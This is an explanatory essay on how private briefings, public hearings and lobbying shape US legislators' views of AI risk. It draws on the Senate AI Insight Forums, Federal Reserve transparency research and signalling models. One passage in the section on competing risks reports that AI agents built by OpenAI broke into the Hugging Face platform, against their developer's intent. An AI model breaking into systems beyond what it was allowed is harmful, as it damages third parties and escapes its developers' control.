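# How closed-door expert briefings shape legislators' beliefs about AI risk

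## How legislators learn about AI, in private and in public

A closed-door briefing is a meeting in which invited speakers inform legislators without press or public present. Since 2023, members of the US Congress have held many such briefings on artificial intelligence (AI), and legislators in Britain and the European Union also meet AI companies and advocates in private. These legislators also learn about AI from public hearings, reports by appointed experts and written submissions. Organisers and critics of the private meetings disagree about whether the meetings change what legislators believe about the risks of AI, and whether legislators hear about different risks there than they do through public channels.

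Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has encountered both a private and a public session on AI with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the speakers' list. On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of his closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. VentureBeat listed 22 participants, including Huang. Schumer and three co-hosts were to ask the questions. Axios reported beforehand that other senators could not make remarks or question the speakers. They could submit written questions, according to CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren criticizes upcoming closed-door AI summit between senators, tech leaders*. "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," Warren told Raw Story on the way out.

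Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, thanked the chairman for holding the hearing "here in public" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She later asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips, and he answered, "Not that I recall." CBS News reported the exchange the same day in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

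The comparison is slightly too favorable to the hearing. The committee wanted Huang to account for a scandal, whereas Schumer wanted his guests to teach. A senator who presses a reluctant witness on camera may get a good clip but learn little.

### Four channels

Besides closed-door briefings, legislators hear from outsiders about AI in three main ways. A public hearing is a committee session in which witnesses testify and answer legislators' questions on the record. An advisory body is a standing or temporary group of appointed experts that gives a government or legislature written advice. A public consultation is an open call for written responses to a government's proposals. The table shows the usual arrangement for each; the hearing row follows US Senate practice.

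| Channel | Who chooses the speakers | Who may ask questions | What record remains | Who can contradict a speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-door briefing | The organiser: a party leader, a single legislator, or a company or group that asks for the meeting | Whoever the organiser allows | Often only a guest list and what people tell reporters afterwards; sometimes written statements | Other invited speakers, and legislators if the format lets them talk |
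| Public hearing | The committee, usually with both parties proposing witnesses | Committee members, in turn | Written testimony, a transcript or recording, written answers to later questions | Committee members, other witnesses, and anyone who watches |
| Advisory body | The government or legislature that appoints it | Mainly its own members, within their terms of reference | Usually a written report; the discussion behind it may stay private | Fellow members, and outsiders once the report is out |
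| Public consultation | Nobody: anyone may respond | The government, through the questions it prints | Written responses, which governments often publish or summarise | Other respondents, though they may not see each other's replies in time |

A briefing can be a classified session for a hundred senators or a meeting with one advocate in a member's office. Schumer's forum belongs in the first row because the speakers came by invitation, the senators came to learn and the press stayed outside, although its schedule described it as a dialogue between experts and not a traditional hearing or briefing. Just before Huang's Senate testimony, a small group of House members questioned him in private, which is harder to classify. ABC News' *Jensen Huang testimony live updates* (2026) called this a "closed-door transcribed interview". It was closer to a hearing than to a briefing because the members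 asked the questions and a transcript remains, though the public could not watch.

Organisers of hearings also have plenty of discretion. Committees generally try to cover a range of views but may invite witnesses from only one side, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. On most committees, the minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings, but it seldom invokes this right formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. Committees often put witnesses with opposing views on the same panel so that they can respond to each other in front of the members.

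Questioning at hearings is also limited. According to the companion guide, *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026), some committees give each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who boycotted the 2023 forum, told Raw Story that he would have preferred the executives to be under oath. A hearing would not necessarily have put them under oath, because most committees rarely swear in witnesses when the subject is legislation and use the oath mainly for investigations and confirmations.

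A firmer difference between public and private sessions is the record they leave. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* require a U.S. Senate committee to meet in public unless a majority votes, in open session, to close the meeting for one of a few listed reasons. The committee must also post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days. These rules apply to committees, but Schumer convened the forums as majority leader, with three colleagues, so no committee had to vote on closing them. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate has released no comprehensive record of the discussions. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had objected to the private format from the start. Much of what outsiders know comes from journalists who collected guest lists and called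 the guests.

### From an invitation to a law

A briefing can affect the law only if several steps occur. Someone invites speakers and legislators, and the legislators attend and pay attention. At least some of them form a new belief and take a public position that reflects it. The legislature then makes room on its agenda and passes a law. The process can fail at any step, and outsiders can see some steps much better than others.

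Invitations to large events usually become public. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to colleagues about a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Curi (2026) reported the letter in *Scoop* a week before the briefing, giving the time and naming three speakers: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. Such a letter does not show who attended. One-to-one meetings are even harder to trace because they may leave no public record unless one side discloses them.

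Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted attendance at the Senate forums and found that only two senators besides the hosts came to the one about doomsday scenarios, while five came to the national security forum on the same day. But these counts include senators who stayed for only part of a session and exclude the staff in the room, who may have briefed their bosses afterwards.

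Observers can tell what interests legislators from the questions they ask. When the format keeps most legislators silent, observers have only occasional personal accounts to go on. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, gave Raw Story an unusually specific account of the 2023 forum, drawn from a notebook full of notes. Elon Musk had warned of a "civilization risk" from AI, a term she had not heard before. She had also learned that AI systems might need audits, and that algorithms can reinforce discrimination, which puzzled her.

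Lummis heard some new ideas, but that doesn't show whether she believed Musk or still thought about audits a month later. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same legislators the same questions before and after a briefing, and also ask similar legislators who didn't attend. Almost nobody does this. Legislators have little time for surveys, and those who answer may give the answer that would look best if it leaked. Researchers therefore measure what legislators do in public: signing open letters, giving speeches, wording bills, and cosponsoring them, which means formally signing on in support. Experiments on briefings often rely on such measures too.

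Because of this substitution, it is important to distinguish three terms. A legislator's belief is what he or she privately thinks, a position is what the legislator publicly supports, and the agenda is what the legislature spends its time on. In her opening statement at the Huang hearing, Warren took the position that she wanted to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. The agenda that morning was chip exports to China and Huang's own conduct, which took up nearly four hours. Neither shows which AI risk Warren privately thinks most likely. Beliefs, positions and the agenda can also change independently. A senator may leave a briefing alarmed but say nothing because the party leadership would dislike it, and another may cosponsor a bill as a favour to a colleague without changing her mind about anything.

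Bills are the most precise public evidence of what legislators fear from AI, because drafters have to write down what they want to prevent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. That wording suggests a fear that AI research will outpace the people in charge of it, but it doesn't show whether the sponsors got that fear from a briefing, a newspaper, their voters or somewhere else.

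The order of events also makes it hard to tell whether the briefing changed anyone's mind. Sanders had already proposed a pause in AI development when he invited his colleagues, and his letter referred to a former Anthropic employee's widely read post about leaving the company over AI dangers. A senator who attended the briefing and later came out for a pause might have been persuaded there, might have gone because she was already worried, or might have followed the same news as Sanders and reached the same view without Hinton's help. Counting cosponsors after the event cannot distinguish between these explanations.

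### The risks that compete for time

A legislature can deal with only a few problems at once because committee hearing days and floor time are limited. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get a legislature's attention and others do not, and it can happen without any change of belief. For example, a senator may have thought for years that online fraud and engineered viruses are both serious. After a vivid briefing on viruses, she may spend the spring on them and stop pushing for action on fraud, even though she still considers fraud just as serious as before.

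The AI risks in this competition fall roughly into five groups:

- present harms, meaning damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and fake sexual images;
- jobs, including layoffs, lower pay and the use of AI to manage workers;
- misuse, where people use AI to make weapons or break into computers;
- rivalry with China, which covers both the fear of falling behind and the fear that China's military will use American technology;
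- loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' and users' intentions in ways people cannot stop, and extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people.

Categories of AI risk can overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was both a computer break-in and a case of AI systems doing what their developer had not intended. A legislator could classify it as hacking or as loss of control, and that choice affects which experts they call and what sort of bill they write.

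Privacy alone also doesn't determine which group of risks comes up. Five days after news of Sanders's briefing, Schumer asked for a classified one for all senators. He wanted administration officials to explain how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a report in a local New York outlet. Sanders's speakers were to discuss dangers to humanity. Hickok and Rotenberg, who want the work done in public, say Americans worry about jobs, children's safety, privacy, cyberattacks and the growing power of technology companies. Their list, which comes from an opinion piece rather than a poll, includes neither China nor extinction.

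### Why AI is a hard case

Legislators depend on outsiders for most technical subjects, and even more so for AI. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) reported that Congress was short of people who understood the technology when it began trying to regulate it. Many members were therefore learning the subject while writing rules for it. Schumer gave this as his reason for the forums. Fortune (2023) reported that he defended their closed format by citing the need to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and compared it to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that put about $280 billion into areas including semiconductor manufacturing.

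AI is also a new subject, so a briefing can influence legislators more than it would on a familiar one. On farm subsidies or hospital funding, a senator has years of votes, letters from home and settled party lines to go by, and one more expert is unlikely to make much difference. Many senators had none of that on AI in 2023, and a single afternoon's briefing could introduce them to a concept like Musk's "civilization risk". But what legislators learn about AI goes out of date quickly, and lawmaking is slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of progress.

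The companies that build the most advanced AI systems see them first, test them before release and hold the records of what went wrong, but they also sell them. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, planned to tell the 2023 forum that the government should not license AI, because licences would favour large, well-funded incumbents. This was not plain self-interest, since IBM is itself large and well funded, but it was still a company's advice on how the government should treat companies. A senator with no technical staff would have found it hard to separate what Krishna knew about AI from what IBM wanted. Some people outside the companies also have relevant knowledge. Cotra, one of Sanders's speakers, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in from outside OpenAI, though outside investigators still depend a good deal on what a company lets them see.

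People who agree on all of this still disagree about closed-door briefings. Some hold that privacy helps legislators learn, because they can admit ignorance and speakers can be frank. Others argue that direct access to policymakers determines which risks legislators hear about, so private briefings favour whoever can get into them. Still others think events and party politics influence legislators far more than any briefing does.

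## The case for privacy: legislators learn more when nobody is watching

Defenders of closed-door briefings think legislators learn more in private, where they can ask basic questions and drop views that turn out to be wrong. A senator who asks on camera how a language model works may find the clip in an opponent's advertisement, and if she says a witness has changed her mind, she may look unreliable. She is therefore tempted to spend her five minutes on a speech for voters. Defenders also expect experts to be franker in private. An engineer might tell a few senators that her company doesn't understand why its model misbehaved, or describe a weakness that hackers could use, but it would be unwise to do either in front of the press. Schumer made a mild version of this argument when he defended the closed 2023 forums.

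*Secret Government* (2021), a work of political philosophy, proposes that legislators should normally deliberate behind closed doors. The plan covers much of the debate in committees and adds secret ballots, according to a passage in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Citizens would learn how many legislators voted for a bill but not which ones. One reason for the secrecy is that politicians avoid changing position because voters dislike representatives who do, according to another passage, quoted in the Independent Institute's review. The public could not tell who had changed position during the American constitutional convention, because it saw only the finished constitution. But the book supports secrecy only if outsiders have some way to hold the participants to account and the legislature chooses those participants carefully. An informal briefing does not meet the first condition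 if the only record it leaves is a guest list.

Defenders of privacy also doubt that ordinary citizens are the ones watching. According to The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015), citizens rarely comment at public commissions or read politicians' disclosure statements, while businesses, advocacy groups and political consultants do. If that is right, opening a meeting mostly helps organised groups see which legislators are wavering.

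### Why watched legislators posture

*Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), by the political scientist David Stasavage, models how an audience could make representatives behave worse. It adapts an earlier model from Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, in which two agents bargain, each on behalf of a person or group called the principal. The principals don't know how good their agents are at judging what the other side will accept. They watch the whole negotiation if the doors are open, but see only the result if the doors are closed. Fingleton and Raith found that less skilled agents bargain more aggressively when the doors are open, to pass for skilled ones.

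In Stasavage's version, voters are unsure whether their representative shares their aims, and she knows more than they do about what deal is possible. She can make a tough demand, which brings more if the other side accepts but may wreck the talks, or a moderate one. A loyal representative might choose the moderate demand because she knows the other side will go no further, but a disloyal one might choose it because she doesn't care. Voters who see the demand can't tell which she is, so even a loyal representative has a reason to make the tough demand and risk a breakdown. Behind closed doors, voters see only the outcome, which reveals less about her because it also depends on the other side, so she has less to gain from posturing.

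The same reasoning applies when legislators are exchanging views instead of bargaining. Suppose most voters in a senator's state want the country to build AI as fast as possible, and she privately suspects they are wrong. To use invented numbers, a good decision by her committee is worth 20 points to her, and speaking up would raise the chance of one by 10 percentage points, so she expects to gain 0.10 × 20 = 2 points by speaking. If voters hear her, some will think she has switched sides, which she counts as a loss of 5 points. On camera, the loss is larger than the gain, so she repeats the popular view. In a closed room with a 20% chance of a leak, the expected loss is only 0.20 × 5 = 1 point, so she says what she thinks. If the chance of a leak is above 40%, the expected loss exceeds 2 points and she keeps her doubts to herself.

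If every doubter on the committee hides their doubts to protect their reputation, doubters and believers give the same speech, and their colleagues learn nothing from listening. Stasavage reached this result in a 2007 paper on public debate. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) summarises it as showing that a strong enough concern for reputation stops any information from getting through.

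But the same arithmetic applies to a senator who has a bad reason to desert her voters, such as a favour to a company. Privacy makes that easier too, and it takes away the evidence her voters would need to catch her. Simone Chambers, a political theorist, told IVN, an American political news site, that people who deliberate behind closed doors must be prepared to justify doing so. She does not oppose private meetings, and she contributed to the transparency section of an American Political Science Association report that saw value in them. Her academic work on secrecy raises a further worry, that people in a closed room can persuade one another with reasons that suit everyone present but would fail in front of the people outside. Similarly, if a speaker gives senators a wrong figure in private, nobody corrects it unless someone in the room knows better.

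In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes used a model and a laboratory experiment to compare committees whose talk and votes were secret with committees that made public either their votes alone or both. In their model, both kinds of openness stop members from pooling what they know, but openness also makes them less likely to abandon the status quo when it was right. The error rates in the laboratory largely fitted these predictions. If the status quo is a country without much AI law, open debate would make a harmful new law less likely and a necessary one harder to pass. So even someone who accepts that privacy helps committees pool information has to decide whether passing a harmful law would be worse than failing to pass a necessary one.

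### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The best evidence from a real institution comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could guess that later ones would be published too. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said when they expected publication.

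Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, told the House Banking Committee that Fed policymakers tried out half-formed ideas in their meetings and often changed their views as they listened. He said that publishing the record might reduce it to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. They measured whether members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposal, because formal votes hide most disagreement. Iaryczower and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. Members became less likely to voice dissent once they knew about the transcripts. Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper had found this change in opinions on both the current interest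 rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning about its next move.

Iaryczower and colleagues studied 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and counted a disagreement whenever a member's preferred interest rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. When the meetings were secret, governors disagreed 29% of the time. After 1993, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and about 4 among regional presidents.

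A simple before-and-after comparison is weak because the economy and the committee also changed in the 1990s. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) begins with the same kind of comparison. It follows the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery, from four years before it to four years after, and treats the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first present their readings of the economy, which they have prepared over several weeks. Then they discuss what to do about interest rates, and have to respond to the chairman and to one another.

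| Change in the average member's contribution after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −15.7% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the interest-rate discussion, members gave longer and more technical speeches, interrupted less and asked far fewer questions. This is roughly what Greenspan had feared. The drop in questions matters most for the argument about legislators, because people in a meeting find out what they don't know by asking. Some of the change may come from the transcripts themselves, though, since the Fed lightly edited them after 1993 to make them easier to read and may have removed short interjections.

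Hansen and colleagues therefore put more weight on a comparison between newer and more experienced members. Newcomers are still building their reputations, so publication should affect them more, whereas editing and the state of the economy should affect everyone about equally. Newcomers cut back on statements and questions in the interest-rate discussion more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed did. The additional drop was 34% of the earlier average for statements and 52% for questions. Newcomers also kept to a narrower range of topics, and their choice of topics suggested slightly less willingness to dissent. That last result is fragile, because the same comparison using Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

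Publication also had benefits. In the first part of the meeting, newcomers cited more numbers and covered more varied topics than before, relative to their experienced colleagues, which suggests that they had prepared harder. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, then became more likely to take up topics the newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. Their measure of influence tracks topics, so it can't show whether the newcomers were right. Still, a senator who expects cameras may also prepare harder, or have her staff do so, and defenders of privacy seldom count that benefit.

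Iaryczower and colleagues asked whether members gave better advice in secret. They used members' recommendations to estimate each member's leanings, knowledge and concern for reputation, then calculated how often members would have been right with and without publication. A recommendation counted as right if it favoured looser policy in a recession or tighter policy in a boom. By their estimates, members would have been right more often with secrecy in booms, but more often with publication in recessions and overall. Publication helped mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their biases. These results come from a model and depend on its definition of a correct recommendation, but they weaken the assumption that a speaker who performs for an audience must be giving worse advice.

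Iaryczower and colleagues found that after 1993, when secrecy ended, the regional bank presidents became more responsive to unemployment in their own districts, pushing for lower rates when it was high compared with the national figure. They found no clear sign of this under secrecy. This helps the case for privacy because even bank presidents, who don't face voters, seem to have given more weight to local interests when they had an audience, much as critics of televised hearings say senators do.

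Candid talk may also have moved out of the meetings. By the totals in Calomiris (2020), the governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 and only four from 1994 to 2013. Calomiris writes that members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Such private talks can't explain everything Hansen and colleagues found, because their results grew stronger when they left the governors out. But if Congress opened up its briefings, senators and experts could likewise hold the useful conversation in somebody's office the day before.

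### Parliaments and lobbyists in private

The evidence on politicians is less clear-cut than the evidence on central bankers. *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures* (Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2005) compared the quality of debate across parliamentary settings, using full sessions and committee meetings from the late 1980s and 1990s in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Britain. It found that debate was better when it was not public. Debate was also better in second chambers, in presidential systems, in countries where parties govern by consensus and on issues that did not divide the parties much. The improvement was mainly in how respectfully speakers treated one another and one another's arguments.

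Respect probably helps people learn, but a respectful committee can still reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers also picked the debates deliberately, and a closed committee differs from a full session in other ways besides privacy, since it is smaller and its members know one another. One Swiss debate shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of privacy. *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* describes a parliamentary committee that met in private to discuss an article on language, and independent coders judged one of its sessions "truly deliberative". But the committee also worked within a consensus system, on an issue that did not divide the parties much, and its members wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Holding a briefing in private in Washington would not create those other conditions.

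Many theorists of deliberation would have predicted the opposite result. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas has always insisted that good deliberation must be public, according to Steiner's *Public openness of deliberation* (2012). Theorists usually argue that an audience forces speakers to justify themselves in terms other people could accept. Claudia Landwehr thinks it may be enough to leave the doors "ajar", so that interested citizens, journalists and researchers can come in but the committee need not perform for a large audience. Steiner's co-author André Bächtiger has warned against treating good debate as the only goal. Bächtiger and Beste (2017) point out that institutions that improve deliberation sometimes make politicians less responsive and accountable.

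If an audience civilises speakers, its absence should matter most with lobbyists, who have an obvious interest to push. *Backstage behaviour?* (Naurin, 2007) compares that theory with a rival one from negotiation research, which holds that openness hardens positions and makes problems harder to solve. For a book published the same year, Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about invented scenarios and compared their answers with once-confidential business lobbying letters. He concluded that publicity has less of a civilising effect than its supporters believe, because business lobbyists also appeal to the public interest behind closed doors.

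That is only partly reassuring for a legislator in a briefing. A lobbyist who talks about the public interest in private may mean it, or may know that it persuades officials. IBM, for example, framed its case against AI licences as a matter of public interest. People can also use private channels to make deals. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports an experiment in which participants who had to compete for a share did this through private messages. When the researchers made all messages public, the shares became more equal.

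### A central bank committee and a room of senators

The Fed studies measure what committee members say to one another before they make a decision. Legislators in a briefing mostly listen to outsiders and decide nothing, so the results apply to briefings only in part.

The Fed findings apply best where legislators can talk. The fall in questions among people whose job is to set interest rates suggests that senators with little background in AI would hold back at least as much in front of cameras. Senators also have to worry about voters, while Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years and never face an election. But most senators at the September 2023 forum weren't allowed to ask questions aloud, so they had no chance to admit ignorance even in private. Privacy could still have made the guests franker, but the Fed studies did not test that because they followed only the committee's own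 members.

The forum was also much less private than Fed meetings before 1993. Committee members had believed no record of their words would survive, and even after the change, outsiders could not read them for five years. At the forum, the guests shared a room with many senators, some of whom spoke to reporters the same day. In terms of the invented example, the chance of a leak was probably well above 40%. Some of the audiences that mattered most were also in the room. A senator would have had to voice an unpopular doubt in front of party colleagues, and a chief executive would have had to admit a safety problem in front of competitors.

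Fed members also differ from legislators in expertise. They arrive with staff forecasts and weeks of preparation, and can often spot a weak argument themselves. They react to a definite proposal from a chair who, as the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) explains, has far more power over the outcome than anyone else. Voiced dissent is a good measure of candour in that setting, but a briefing usually has no proposal to dissent from. Even private dissent is a position a member takes, and none of these studies measured whether meeting in private made members' beliefs more accurate. An experiment with group deliberation in a state legislature comes closer to the people and the question at issue.

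The case for privacy applies best to a small meeting, perhaps between one legislator and one expert in an office. The legislator can ask anything with little risk of a leak, but nobody else is there to tell her when the expert is wrong.

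## The case against: whoever gets into the room decides which risks are heard

Critics of closed-door briefings worry more about who gets to speak than about how frankly they speak. They argue that legislators come away with the speakers' priorities, and that money, status and connections strongly influence who speaks. If they are right, legislators who learn more in private may still learn almost nothing about some risks of AI.

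The best experimental evidence for the critics' argument concerns access, the chance to speak to a policymaker directly, rather than influence over what the policymaker then does.

### Who gets a meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used these requests for an experiment. Everyone due to attend was a local member of the group who had donated to political campaigns. The researchers grouped similar offices in threes. One randomly chosen office in each group received an email describing the attendees as "local campaign donors", and the other two received the same email with "local constituents" instead.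 The emails didn't say which campaigns the donors had supported.

| Who met the group | Offices told of "constituents" (127) | Offices told of "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

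Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors (in 12 of 64 offices, against 7 of 127). A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries. For members of Congress themselves, the numbers were five and three, a difference that could more easily be chance. The donors' main advantage was that they more often met someone with a say over policy; they were not clearly more likely to get a meeting at all.

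The change in the email was tiny, so an executive who hands over a large cheque in person might well gain more access. But Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the offices reacted this way. Staff may have hoped for donations, or they may have assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill. The experiment is also weak evidence about people whom legislators want to meet anyway. Many senators would probably find time for Nvidia's Jensen Huang even if he had never donated to a campaign.

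### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists mostly use their access to talk to legislators who already agree with them, which would seem to make that access matter little. Researchers noticed this pattern in the 1960s and found it odd, because a lobbyist who wants to persuade legislators or buy their votes ought to concentrate on the undecided. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains the pattern by treating lobbying as a form of help. Legislators care about many issues and have too little staff time for all of them. A lobbyist specialises in one or two, and can supply research, draft amendments, speeches and a count of likely votes. This help lets a legislator do more of what she already wanted to do.

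Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist writes a speech on AI that would have taken the staff four hours. If the office divides the saved time in the same proportions as before, AI gets one more hour and other issues get three, so the lobbyist has mostly helped other people's causes. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, where the help depends on how much work the office puts in. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the staff spend on AI, each staff hour produces two hours of work. The office may then move four hours from other issues to AI, so that 14 staff hours produce 28 hours of work on it.

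Nobody in this example has changed their beliefs or position on AI, but the legislator's contribution to the agenda has shifted, and some other issue has lost four hours a week. A researcher who looked only for changed votes would miss this. Hall and Deardorff think earlier studies of lobbying underestimated its effect for this reason.

Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, groups without money have a better chance of being heard than the donor experiment might suggest. A legislator has good reason to meet a charity that can't help her get re-elected, as long as it shares her aims and has done useful research. But research and professional lobbyists are expensive, and businesses can afford far more of both. They therefore conclude that each legislator may honestly be serving her constituents while the legislature as a whole spends too much of its time on the concerns of well-funded groups.

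The theory fits a one-to-one meeting better than a briefing for all senators, where the organiser invites allies, opponents and the undecided. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try direct persuasion only when a legislator has weak preferences, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. In 2023, many senators had weak preferences on AI, but no major AI bill was close to a vote. Much of the lobbying that mattered then may have been an attempt to get sympathetic offices working on AI.

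### Issues that never come up

In their 1962 essay *Two Faces of Power*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that counting who wins open decisions misses part of what power is. People also exercise power when they use rules, procedures, or shared ideas about what is worth discussing to confine politics to issues that are safe for them. Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making". A textbook from Salt Lake Community College calls it the second dimension of power, or the "mobilization of bias".

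A guest list can keep a risk off the agenda even when nobody opposes action on it. Suppose the organiser of a private briefing invites a chip executive and a retired general. The two may argue fiercely about exports to China, and a senator may leave feeling that she has heard both sides. Neither guest mentions discrimination by the AI software that landlords use to screen tenants, because neither knows anything about it. No senator asks about it, no staff member drafts a bill, and there is no vote for a researcher to count.

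This argument is hard to test because almost any missing topic can serve as evidence for it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from a more general bias in the system, and says that their approach does not help empirical research. An organiser who deliberately leaves out a critic and one who only invites people she has heard of may end up with the same guest list. A topic can also be absent because the same legislators spent the previous week on it in committee. To show that a private briefing narrowed the agenda, a researcher would at least have to compare its topics with those of public hearings from the same period and look at what the legislature did next.

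### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

Even when a risk comes up, the speaker may exaggerate it or play it down. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed adviser who wants something slightly different from the person he advises. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version, which applies easily to an AI law.

Suppose the right strictness for the law is a number t between 0 (no rules) and 1 (the strictest possible rules). The adviser knows t. The legislator knows only that every value is equally likely. She chooses a strictness y, and her loss is (y − t)², so large mistakes hurt her much more than small ones. The adviser's loss is (y − t − b)², so he always wants the law to be stricter, by an amount b, than she would want if she knew t. She knows he has this bias, but he can say anything without penalty, and she can't check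 it.

Let b be 0.1. If she simply believed him, he would add 0.1 to every number, reporting 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. She would expect that and subtract it again, he would exaggerate further, and exact figures would soon be worthless. He can still be believed if he says something vaguer, namely whether t is above or below some cut-off c. On hearing "below", she picks the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "above", she picks the middle of the upper range, (c + 1)/2. He will tell the truth on both sides of the cut-off only if he is indifferent between the two answers when t is exactly c. His preferred law at that point, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between her two choices:

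c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The legislator chooses 0.15 when the expert says "below 0.3" and 0.65 when the expert says "above 0.3". If the truth is 0.2, the expert wants a law of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below 0.3", because exaggerating would produce a law too strict even for him.

The more biased the adviser is, the less the legislator learns from him. Under the general rule in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides (Dean 2017), the adviser could send a third credible message only if b were below 1/12, or about 0.083. With b at 0.1, he is therefore limited to two. The cut-off reaches zero at b = 0.25, and at or above that level the legislator learns nothing from him.

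But a mildly biased adviser still helps the legislator. With no advice she would choose 0.5, and her average loss would be about 0.083. With the two messages it falls to about 0.031. If she let him write the law, it would always miss her ideal by 0.1, and her loss would be 0.01. This is awkward for critics of industry influence, because a legislator who knows very little may be sensible to let a somewhat biased expert draft the law, even though every law she passes will then be biased in the same direction.

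This adviser is also more informative when he argues against his own leaning, because "below 0.3" narrows the truth to a smaller range than "above 0.3" does. By the same logic, a company that wants light rules tells a senator more when it admits to a danger than when it denies one.

If a second adviser also knows t but wants the law to be laxer by 0.1, the first can credibly say whether t is above 0.2, and the second whether it is above 0.8. The first adviser's cut-off falls from 0.3 because exaggerating now gets him a law of 0.5 instead of 0.65, which tempts him more. Together the advisers place t in one of three ranges, and the legislator's average loss drops to about 0.019. In theory, two opposed advisers can do even better because each can expose the other's exaggerations, but this depends on how the legislator reacts when they contradict each other.

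That is a good argument for inviting opponents to the same briefing, but it relies on assumptions that often fail for AI. The legislator in the model knows which way each adviser leans and by how much. A senator listening to an AI company that asks for licences may not know whether it wants a safer industry or fewer small competitors. The model also starts with an agreed question. Two speakers who disagree about how strictly to license powerful AI systems can correct each other on licensing, but both may forget about fraud. A balanced panel protects a legislator against slanted answers, but it can still cover too few subjects.

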